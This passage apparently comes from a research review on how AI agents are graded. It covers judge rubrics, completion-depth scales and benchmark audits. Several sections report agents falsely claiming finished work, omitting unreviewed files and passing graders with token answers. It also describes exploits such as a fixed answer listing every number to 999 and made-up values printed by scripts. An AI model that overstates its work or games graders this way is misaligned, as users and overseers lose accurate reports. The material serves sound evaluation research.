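Quinn and colleagues tried to improve the judge's rubric instead of replacing the judge. Their method, RubricForge, starts with the generic rubric that passed 9 of 52 failed airline and retail runs. The judge applies it to 85 training runs. A model then receives the runs that the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and writes a rubric that describes the visible evidence better. The method keeps whichever version does best on 26 other runs.

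The new rubric reduced false passes by a third, from 9 to 6, although the paper describes this as about half as many. The whole reduction comes from three runs. In one, the agent explained how much a customer would save by downgrading some flights but never made the change. In another, it announced that a certificate was available without verifying the order. The third is the booking with the payment error described earlier.

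The two rubrics agreed on every other run. If chance decided each disagreement, all three would fall on the same side one time in four, so the result is not significant (p = 0.248).

With the new rubric, the judge's agreement with the true outcomes rose from 45 to 48 of the 62 runs. Marking every run as a failure would have agreed on 52, and the judge recognised only 2 of the 10 successes under either rubric. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the judge wrongly passed 22 of 47 failed runs, down from 23. The same 7-billion-parameter model served as agent and judge, so a stronger judge might have gained more from the new rubric, or might not have needed it.

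### Judging the reply or every step

A judge may do better if it sees more of the run. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how much better by building a simulated support desk where a script handles every request correctly, then planting one fault at a time in copies of these clean runs.

There were six types of fault, with 50 runs of each. Four types, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply unchanged. In the fifth, the agent stopped early and sent a holding message. In the sixth, it did everything right but added an invented promise to its reply.

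One judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. The other saw every step and had instructions to check each one. Both used the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5. Mohammadi compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

| Runs | Reply only: flagged | Reply only: paired | Every step: flagged | Every step: paired |
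|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that leave the reply unchanged | 55% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Early stop | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| Clean runs | 33% | | 0% | |

The reply-only judge flagged 55% of the faults in the first row, but its input was identical for the faulty run and the clean one, so it flagged both equally often and detected nothing. Reporting only the 55% would wrongly suggest that the judge can detect some of these faults.

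Showing the judge every step solved that problem completely, but it hardly helped with invented promises. In one run, the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the record mentioned no subscription. The judge checked all six steps, found each correct and approved the run with a confidence of 0.92.

Of the four invented sentences, the judge flagged one, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. It had the evidence to reject them but rarely compared the reply with the record. A version that saw every step and was told to judge the reply did only slightly better, with a paired discrimination of +0.26.

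Mohammadi also had the same model act as the agent in 60 runs. A program found that 13 of them failed, all because the agent stopped early. The judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of the 13, although it caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if the matter were settled. The sample is small and the model is weak, but the results suggest that planted faults are easier to catch than the false successes agents produce on their own.

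### What agents report about unfinished work

A judge that trusts an agent's reports does less harm if those reports are usually true. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether they are usually true with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks that includes a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit in each model's context window, so every task was feasible.

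Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as reviewed if a single line unique to it had appeared in any tool result. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unreviewed in 67.9% of runs.

Claude Opus 4.8 then used the agent's report and the list of untouched files to judge whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed a complete review.

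| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete runs: false claim | Incomplete runs: gap left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 52.8% | 27.5% |

Overall, 80.4% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually omitted what was unfinished, so a detector that looks for confident phrases might miss most of its misleading reports.

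The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, and agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%. The last two groups missed more because they had not read the relevant lines, not because of what they claimed. But the users of agents that admitted a gap knew that the review was incomplete.

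In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to hand part of the work to subagents or forbade it. Requiring subagents increased coverage, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

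### False claims in real coding sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from developers' own work for moments when a developer corrected the coding agent or objected to what it did. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. This is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how many reports were false, and it excludes false claims that developers didn't notice.

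That requires checking reports that nobody complained about. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) did this for 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of public coding sessions that Tang and colleagues had also used. They compared each claim with the record of the session up to that point. They found that 162 reports (37.2%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

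Many of these claims contained smaller errors than a false report of success, such as a wrong file count. Yang and colleagues separately classified the errors in 339 claims that the agent withdrew after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these claims, the agent had overstated what its work achieved.

Most of these agents had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for the previous version. A judge that looked for passing tests or a good health check would have passed both runs.

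Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra their list of common errors and has it compare each claim with the session record. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. Given only a one-line request, the same model found 59.7%, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, though on a different task. Both the model and the instructions seem to matter.

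FaithDetector has an advantage over a word counter because it checks claims against records, and rephrasing a false claim doesn't make it match them. But Yang and colleagues warn that training agents against any imperfect detector may teach them to evade it.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, uses a stricter definition of a false report. It counted a final report as false only if the report contradicted what the coding agent had done, delivered or already seen in its feedback. Failing the hidden tests later did not make a report false. By this rule, 6 of 42 reports on newly created agents were false, as were 3 of 19 reports on agents that the coding agent had tried to improve.

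All nine false reports were among the 40 claims of completion, and none were among the 21 reports of partial completion or failure, which matches the pattern in AppWorld. In one false report, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another, Qwen3.6 described its agent as complete and validated one round after both practice cases had scored 5 out of 100.

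The agents that these coding agents delivered also made false claims. In a third group of tasks, which added features to existing agents, 13 of the 33 delivered agents reported results that their own logs or stored data contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change exactly once, but the record showed that it had never applied the change.

The rates in these studies range from about 15% of AgentSWE's final reports to 80% of OverclaimBench's incomplete reviews, mainly because the studies count different things. AgentSWE includes reports on finished work and counts only outright contradictions, while OverclaimBench looks only at unfinished work and counts silence as misleading.

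### Why agents overstate their work

A common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of completion. If the grader can't tell a finished task from a convincing report of one, the model earns the reward for the report and may earn less for admitting that the task is unfinished. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that o3 made false claims because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

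In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, wrong code made up a shrinking share of developers' complaints over time and misreporting a growing one, as one would expect if rewards measure code well and honesty badly. But the growth in misreporting was not significant within either code-editor or command-line sessions, the two kinds they studied. Command-line sessions had more misreporting and became more common over time, so that shift could account for some of the trend.

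Smyth and colleagues leave open a second explanation, in which the graders made no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, training would have rewarded doing the work and claiming to have done it equally. An agent could have learned either habit, and the difference would appear only on longer and more tedious tasks. Better graders would address grading mistakes, but this second problem calls for training tasks that some agents fail to finish.

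An agent might also lose track of what it has read. This could explain why an agent overlooks one file out of fifty, but agents that had covered less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had covered nearly all of it. Losing track is more plausible when subagents do the reading, since the main agent then knows only what they report. Among the Claude models, requiring subagents made incomplete reviews more likely to be misleading.

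Training with short time limits may also teach agents to stop early. That would explain why so many reviews were incomplete, but not why the agents concealed this in their reports.

None of these studies trained agents under different rewards, so they can't show which explanation is right. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI tried to reduce false claims like o3's by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of the incomplete reviews. The change didn't solve the problem, though it may have helped; nobody ran o3 on OverclaimBench for comparison.

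## How to check the depth of completion

A grader can show how far the work got by checking each requirement at several depths. A fail alone does not show this, and neither does a pass from a weak grader. For example, after fixing a bug, one agent may add no test, another may add a test that cannot run, and a third may add a test that passes on any code. None of them has guarded against the bug returning, but each needs a different correction.

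### A scale with five levels

The scale below runs from no work to the effect the task required. Its parts come from published methods, including empty test submissions, nested scores and graders that open the finished work, but the combined scale is a new proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

| Level | Regression test | Citation | Record change | Rubric criterion: state the study's sample size |
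|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Nothing present | No new test | No link | No write call | Nothing about the sample |
| 1. Marker present | A new test file | A link beside the claim | A write call in the log | A remark that the sample was large |
| 2. Marker well formed | The test runs and passes on the fixed code | The link opens | The tool accepts the call | A number of participants |
| 3. Act took effect | The test fails on the original code | The page covers the subject of the claim | The stored record changes | The number refers to the right study |
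| 4. Effect meets the requirement | The test also catches related bugs | The page supports the claim | The record is correct and no other record changed | The number is correct |

The level numbers only show rank order. Moving a citation from level 1 to level 2 requires a working address, while moving it from level 3 to level 4 may take an hour of reading, so an average level would mean very little.

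Level 4 depends on what the task required. A test that passes on the fixed code and fails on the original code is enough if the developer only wants to know when one particular bug returns, but not if the developer wants protection for the whole function. Someone has to decide which of these the task requires before grading starts.

The scale also doesn't measure how the agent did the work. An agent can cite a page that supports its claim without having read it, or correct a record in a way the rules forbid, so reading the source and following the rules need separate checks. When the agent should refuse a request, the record should not change, so the grader has to check the lookup and the refusal instead.

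### From a criterion to a tested grader

The procedure has seven steps.

1. State each criterion as an effect. "Add a regression test" becomes "add a test that fails on the original code and passes on the fixed code". In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents, the author of each checklist item specifies a concrete target, an expected outcome and the evidence that a grader needs to verify it.

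2. Name the cheapest marker that could pass. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to download a dataset and count the units of text in it. The grader checked only whether the string "79586" occurred in the answer file, so a file containing that number was enough. One model submitted the number without doing the count and passed.

3. Build three submissions. The do-nothing submission is an empty reply and an untouched workspace. The token-only submission contains the cheapest markers and nothing else. The complete submission is work that a person has checked.

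4. Run the unchanged grader on all three. Only the complete submission should earn the credit.

5. Remove or alter the substance of the complete submission and score it again. A judge may reject a token-only submission because it is short or clumsy, yet credit a polished answer that lacks the required content. Deleting that content, as Fan and Yoon did with rubric answers, leaves the polish in place. For a lookup, the equivalent is to alter what the tool returned.

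6. Count a higher level only if all the lower ones hold. Otherwise a test that fails on all code would get credit for failing on the original.

7. Report the results at every level, and state what each level establishes. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which agents resolve software issues and prove properties of their code, does this for its graders. For example, a pass on its check for faked proofs establishes that the agent did not weaken the specification to make it easy to prove. It doesn't establish that the specification matches the issue.

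The results of the fourth step usually fall into one of these patterns:

| Do-nothing | Token-only | Complete | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Pass | These submissions reveal no fault |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | The grader credits the marker |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The starting state passes, or the grader treats the absence of failures as success |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The grader is broken or too strict, so the first two results prove nothing |

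The third pattern can come from an ordinary rule such as "every test passed", which is also true when no test ran. *Zero2Repo* (2026), in which agents build whole software projects from scratch, avoids this by giving a reward only if at least one test ran and every test passed.

The sixth step can wrongly fail good work, such as an effective test in an unexpected folder. A simple precaution is to run the higher checks even after a lower one fails, withhold credit for now, and have a person review any submission that fails a low level but passes a high one.

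People who overlook a weakness when writing a grader tend to overlook it again when designing token-only submissions to test it, so someone else should try to fool the grader too. For *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long sequences of calls to online services, an independent reviewer tried to write wrong answers that the finished grader would accept and correct answers that it would reject, and succeeded six times.

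The same benchmark makes its markers hard to fake. In nearly every task, the simulated service returns a distinctive value only on the correct path, while decoy paths return other values. To pass, an agent needs both the right final answer and evidence that it took the correct path.

### One hundred bug fixes

Suppose an agent repairs 100 bugs, and each task also requires a regression test that will detect the bug if it returns. The numbers in this example are invented. Assume that every repair works and only the tests differ.

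| Level | Check | Submissions that reach it | Share of the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent added a test | 92 | 92% |
| 2 | The test passes on the fixed code | 81 | 88% |
| 3 | The test fails on the original code | 60 | 74% |
| 4 | The test catches further seeded bugs | 48 | 80% |

The reported success rate for the same work could be 92%, 81%, 60% or 48%, depending on where the grader stops checking. Graders commonly run the tests once on the fixed code, which gives 81% here. If the tests must also detect the original bug, 21 of those 81 passes, about a quarter, are token credit.

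The right figure is 60% if the task was to detect the original bug, and 48% if it was to protect the function. The difference is twelve tests that detect the original bug but miss the seeded ones, perhaps because each tries a single input. The 48% also depends on which bugs someone chose to seed, just as a mutation score depends on the mutants.

The rule about lower levels also affects the count. Eleven tests fail on the fixed code. If they fail on all code, they also fail on the original code and appear to catch every seeded bug, so counting each level separately would give 71 and 59 instead of 60 and 48.

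The table also shows that the largest drop, 21 submissions, comes between passing on the fixed code and failing on the original. Telling the agent to run each new test on the original code before submitting would address that directly. A developer who saw only the 48% might instead tell the agent to write more tests.

The depth of the check can also change how agents rank. Suppose a second agent's counts are 98, 95, 50 and 44. It leads by 14 points if the grader checks no further than whether the test passes, but trails by 10 if the test must also detect the bug.

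Even a correct count covers only a sample of the agent's work. If an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, a 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks runs from about 50% to 69%.

### What a clean result can rule out

A single token-only submission that passes proves that the grader has a weakness. A set of submissions that all fail proves much less. If the grader passes a share p of such submissions, the chance that it passes none of n is:

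(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true pass rate is 10%, the chance of seeing no passes in 30 submissions is about 4%, so a result of no passes in 30 can't rule out a true rate of about 10%. When none of n submissions pass, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 submissions without a pass.

Wrongly crediting 10% of shallow attempts might be tolerable in a one-off evaluation. In the bug-fix example, 21 tests pass on the fixed code but miss the original bug. A grader that ran the deeper check but wrongly credited a tenth of them would report about 62% instead of 60%. The same error rate is more serious in training, which would reinforce the wrongly credited tests.

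The calculation also assumes that the submissions are independent. Running a deterministic program on thirty copies of one empty test gives a developer no more information than running it on one copy, because the verdict is the same each time. The set should cover different tasks and different kinds of marker, but even then the results don't measure how the grader handles kinds of token act that nobody included.

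### Checking the design of a benchmark

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist helps with the earlier steps because it lists common ways each type of grading goes wrong. Zhu and colleagues drew it up after studying 17 widely used benchmarks. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting. A reviewer gives a benchmark one point for each applicable item it satisfies.

The items on outcome validity differ by grading method. If a program compares stored records, the correct answer should include every state a successful agent could reach. The comparison should also cover records that should stay the same, and the required state should be complex enough that a trivial change is unlikely to match it. If a grader uses tests, people should verify them, and the developers should measure their quality. If it uses a judge, there should be evidence that the judge is accurate and consistent.

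The checklist can catch grading errors like one in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack web applications with known vulnerabilities. In one attack, the agent sends the database a query that makes it pause if a guess about its contents is right, so the agent can learn from the delay. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database log. But the command can appear in the log without running, and an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query.

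That grader stopped at level 1 of the five-level scale. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw had inflated measured performance by 32.5 percentage points. They found a second flaw by noticing that agents passed one type of attack in every trial run. The agents were supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact the server themselves. Blocking this direct contact lowered success rates by 10%.

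In KernelBench, agents write code for graphics processors. The grader ran the code and compared its output with a reference, but it varied only the numbers in the input, not their arrangement in memory or the shape of the data. Code that worked for one arrangement or shape passed even if it would fail for others, which inflated the measured rate of correct code by about 31 percentage points.

Of the ten benchmarks the team assessed, seven had problems with outcome validity, seven had problems with task validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The ten were a selected group of popular benchmarks from 2025, and some have since changed.

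How well a checklist works depends on what its items cover and how closely the reviewer reads the code. On their website, Zhu and colleagues give MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, a perfect 100 for outcome validity. But the checklist has only one outcome-validity item for benchmarks that score work with a quality metric, and that item concerns the choice of metric. A later audit found a fault in the code around the metric. If the metric crashed on a submission, the grader recorded no score, and later steps did not count the missing score as a failure.

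### Attacking the grader

That audit used BenchJack, a system that attacks benchmarks automatically. Wang, Li and colleagues built it on a coding agent in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026). BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and scores a task, then searches for eight classes of flaw, and then writes an exploit that earns the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The exploit has to use the benchmark's official entry point and can rely only on information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

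Two of the eight classes lead directly to token credit. The first is weak string matching, where a task accepts any answer that contains the expected word or number, as many WebArena tasks do. An agent that never reads the question can give one fixed answer listing every whole number from 0 to 999, "yes", "no", "true", "false" and "n/a", and pass every such task whose expected answer is on the list.

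The second class is a gap in the evaluation logic, where the grader checks an easier property than the intended one. In the MLE-bench fault, for example, the code in effect checked that the grader had not reported a failure, when it should have checked that the submission scored well enough for a medal.

To find such gaps, Wang and colleagues recommend running an agent that returns an empty response on every task and treating any task where it scores above zero as having a gap. This is the do-nothing submission from the procedure above. It would have caught the τ-bench tasks that pass when an agent stays silent, but not the WebArena answer, which takes a token-only submission to catch.

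BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them. Neither figure measures credit for token gestures. The most common flaws behind the successful exploits let an agent tamper with the grader or its output rather than earn credit for a token gesture. Weak matching was a main route to a high score only in WebArena, and a logic gap was a main route only in MLE-bench. Many of the 219 flaws affect a single task, and some can't be exploited alone.

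BenchJack can also help repair a benchmark: a second coding agent patches it, and BenchJack attacks the patched version. After one round, almost none of the original exploits worked. But when BenchJack searched for new ones, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. The others had design problems that a small patch could not fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

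The researchers then ran three rounds on those four benchmarks. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all of them, and to zero on WebArena and the desktop-task benchmark OSWorld. This attacker found no more exploits on those two, but a stronger one might.

The loop ends when BenchJack can't produce a working exploit, which would also happen if the grader rejected every submission. Running the complete submission after each patch would reveal this mistake.

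### Measuring how much a shortcut added

BenchJack shows what an agent could do, while HackDetect examines what agents did in finished runs (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*). A judge looks for evidence that the benchmark left a shortcut open, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. A program then confirms that the files and log entries the judge cites exist.

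Where possible, the method also measures how much the shortcut added to the score:

gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

The second score may come from a rerun with the shortcut removed, a corrected grader, or a comparable run that never had access to the shortcut. In the bug-fix example, correcting the grader to run each test on the original code would lower the score from 0.81 to 0.60, a gap of 0.21.

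The largest gap Shao and colleagues report is 1.00, the maximum on a scale from 0 to 1. It occurred in a WildClawBench task where an agent had to summarise a book chapter. The agent read the chapter, then stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the grader gave it full marks. The agent used no trick, so a monitor that searched only for suspicious behaviour could have missed the error.

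In the five cases with a usable comparison, the gaps ranged from 0.447 to 1.00, so a shortcut can account for much or all of a score. We can't estimate the average effect from these cases, because most runs had no second score to compare with.

HackDetect flags runs conservatively. In 53 human-labelled runs on scientific questions, it found 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied a solution from a source, missing about a quarter. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked the answer out.

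Most of its findings also concern leaked answers. Across the audits with complete coverage, 303 of 352 positive runs involved an answer the agent could look up, and only 6 involved a fault in the grading. The overall detection rates are therefore a poor guide to how often graders credit token acts.

### Checking passes after the fact

A developer can also recheck recorded passes in several independent ways. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, applied four checks to work by five models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks:

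- Does the benchmark's own grader give the same result when it runs again on the saved output?
- Can the values in the answer be traced to a command that the agent ran or a source that it read?
- Does the agent's claim of success agree with the regraded result?
- Does the score stay in the same band when the agent repeats the task five times?

Only 19 of 84 recorded passes (22.6%) cleared all four. The other 65 weren't necessarily false passes. Some failed because the agent succeeded on one attempt but not on others, and some because nobody could rerun the grader offline. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes cleared all four, and unstable results caused most of the failures.

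The second check comes closest to measuring the depth of completion. It detects answers that contain the right number even though the agent never calculated it. It found 1 such answer among 22 recorded passes for Claude Opus 5 and 10 among 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sediqin and colleagues tested the check by planting correct answers in runs it had already cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 when the value had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 when a program the agent ran had written the value. An agent could avoid being flagged by putting a made-up number in a one-line script and running it. To catch this, a grader could change the input data and rerun the script. A script that calculates the answer should usually produce a different result, while one that only prints a number will not.

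### Scoring each stage

Nested scores make up the sixth and seventh steps of the procedure, and one benchmark already uses them throughout. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems as personal assistants in eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days. Each world contains 24 problems that the assistant must find and handle. For example, an insurer lists a premium as unpaid although a bank receipt shows the payment, and the assistant must protect the policy before a deadline.

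A grader records whether the assistant opened a relevant source, and then scores five stages. The assistant has to identify the problem, have evidence for it, have that evidence in time, take an action the other party accepts, and achieve a confirmed result. A later stage counts only if the earlier ones hold. For example, if an insurer accepts the assistant's enquiry, the result is still unconfirmed because the policy may still lapse.

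| System | Source opened | Problem identified | Supported by evidence | In time | Action accepted | Result confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (in Codex) | 85.1% | 80.7% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek | 96.5% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Fable | 84.9% | 60.2% | 55.0% | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen | 81.4% | 63.0% | 54.7% | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini | 87.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
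| Grok | 86.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

Astra ranks fourth and Grok third when graded on whether they opened a relevant source, but Astra ranks first and Grok last when graded on confirmed results. If grading stopped at an accepted action, the top two would stay in the same order, but their success rates would be 7 to 9 percentage points higher.

The stages also show that similar overall scores can have different causes. Gemini's biggest drop came between opening a source and identifying the problem. Grok identified slightly more problems but often failed to act on them. Of its 289 timely, well-supported judgments, 128 led to no qualifying action.

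Counting tool calls would not have shown how fully each model completed its tasks. Qwen made 12,553 calls and solved 206 of 576 problems, while Fable made 8,049 and solved 208. About 44% of Qwen's extra calls only reported a risk or set up a reminder to watch for something.

Astra ran in a different software setup from the other five systems, so its lead may not come entirely from the model. DeepSeek's success rate also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

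Nested scoring gives no credit for a successful fix if the assistant guessed the problem correctly without the required evidence. This is reasonable in a test of careful assistance, but a customer whose policy is safe might think the fix deserves credit. Errors in judging the earlier stages can also affect the final score. Two language models judge those stages, and human reviewers examine the runs.

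### Graders that open the work

A judge that can use tools to inspect the work is an alternative for grading slide decks and reports, since no fixed comparison can determine whether they are good.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes such an evaluator for agents that operate desktop and web software. After the agent finishes, its workspace stays open. The evaluator can search the record of the run, take new screenshots, run read-only commands and open files in the original applications.

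The report illustrates this with an agent that has to export a spreadsheet as a PDF. The log shows that the agent gave the export command (level 1 of the scale), a file check shows that a PDF exists (level 3), and comparing the PDF with the spreadsheet shows whether it contains the right data (level 4). A judge that read only the log would have had to guess at the last two.

An evaluator that can click and type may change the work it is grading. NorthCUA therefore saves evidence of the final state before the inspection starts and keeps a separate record of what the evaluator does. The evaluator has to link each verdict to its evidence and state how uncertain it is.

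An evaluator can see all the work and still misjudge it. In Mohammadi's experiment, a judge that saw every step still missed most of the invented promises. Similarly, an evaluator can open a PDF and overlook a wrong total. *Continual Learning Exam* reduces this risk by giving its evaluator human-verified reference material, so the evaluator doesn't have to solve the task to know the right answer. A submission passes only if every item on the checklist passes.

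Sometimes the evidence is unavailable, and a grader limited to pass and fail has to guess. *AGENTEVAL* (Gao, 2026) adds a third verdict, "unknown", for cases where the evidence establishes neither success nor failure.

Gao tested this on 192 runs of customer-service tasks that included a product return. With the full evidence, 187 of the returns were correct. When Gao hid the fields needed to check the returns from the same runs, a simple checker failed all 192, while the new one marked them all as unknown.

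Unknown verdicts turn a single success rate into a range. When Gao hid the evidence for half of the runs, the checker could confirm 92 successes and 4 failures, leaving 96 unknown. If all the unknown runs had failed, the success rate would be 47.9%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 97.9%. The true rate of 97.4% falls inside this range, but the range is too wide to be of much use for comparing agents. A developer can still learn from it that the grader needs more evidence rather than a different threshold.

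The same system distinguishes requested actions from completed ones. In one run, an agent tried to resolve a support ticket under the wrong name, and the system rejected the request and changed nothing. The agent then used the right name and succeeded. A grader that treated every request as a completed action would have recorded a violation that never happened.

An evidence-based verdict still covers only the obligations that someone wrote down. In ten of the 192 runs, the agent completed the return but failed the full task. One customer had asked to return a thermostat and change an order for a mouse, and the agent completed only the return. The check on the return correctly passed that run, but reporting that pass as success on the whole request would have been another false pass.

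## When stricter checks reject real work

Most remedies for token credit give an agent more ways to fail. When a run must pass every check, a new check can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse. It may remove false passes, but it can also fail runs that completed the task.

These false fails accumulate. If each check wrongly fails good work 2% of the time and the mistakes are independent, correct work fails at least one of ten checks 18% of the time. The case against adding checks is strong because many graders already reject correct work.

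### Correct work that benchmarks fail

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them. In 16 runs (10.7%) the agent had done the task, and in another 7 (4.7%) the task was broken.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks |
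|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Stored business records | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

One OSWorld task required agents to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work blocked the agents.

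The 10.7% is the share of fail verdicts that were wrong, whereas the false-fail rate defined earlier is the share of real successes that were failed. If an agent passed 40 of 100 runs, all 40 passes were correct, and 10.7% of the 60 fails were wrong, the grader would have failed about 6.4 of 46.4 real successes, or 14%. The audit covered only fails, so it can't show whether false fails outnumber false passes. The reviewers also disagreed on the 104 runs they all reviewed, with one model judging 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and one group of people judging 20.2% wrong.

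With screenshots, one model found 14 false fails instead of 8, and the other found 10 instead of 6. Giving a grader more evidence can therefore reduce false fails, which adding requirements for the agent can't do.

False fails can also hide much of an agent's ability. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark in which agents load raw data into a warehouse and turn it into tables. A table passes only if all its columns match the reference. Of 660 columns that didn't match, 156 (23.6%) were correct but in a form the scoring script rejected. For example, an agent gave a country's growth rate as 0.0441, but the script expected 4.41.

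The researchers corrected the script and removed 30 columns whose reference values nobody could reliably derive. The same agent then passed 66 tables instead of 46, raising its success rate from 22.7% to 32.5%. A second agent, which had passed 41 tables on the original benchmark, also passed 66 on the corrected one.

Some faults begin in a task's instructions, so a more flexible scoring script can't fix them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which uses language models to look for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, it found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. Seven were in the instructions, four in the reference solutions and only one in a scoring script. That script looked for the drug name "Foscarnet", although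 the instructions required drugs to be listed in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure.

For one question in another benchmark, BIXBench, agents had to compare gene activity in patients and healthy controls. The reference analysis also adjusted for sex, which the question didn't mention, so an agent that followed the question exactly could get a different answer and fail.

BenchGuard also flags problems that may not be real. Five models produced 383 reports on 50 BIXBench tasks for under $15 in total. Together, the reports exactly matched 20 of the 24 problems that experts had already fixed. But when Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 reports that matched none of these problems, they found that only 24 pointed to a strong possible inconsistency. Those 24 covered five separate issues, so someone still has to sort the reports before changing the benchmark.

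The same benchmark can reject correct work and accept wrong work, so none of this shows that graders are generally too strict. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of SWE-bench. Developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the tasks that passed this screening, and a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

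### Whether the manner of working should count

A check on how an agent worked can fail a run even when the result is correct. Whether it should fail the run depends on what the agent did wrong.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied corrupt success on τ-bench. They kept a pass only if a judge found none of six faults: breaking the company's policy, misstating it, claiming actions that didn't match the record, misreporting data, ignoring the customer's wishes, or leaving a question unanswered.

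| Model | Retail: original | Retail: no faults | Airline: original | Airline: no faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original passes had at least one fault, depending on the model and domain. The extra conditions also put Kimi ahead of Mistral on the retail tasks.

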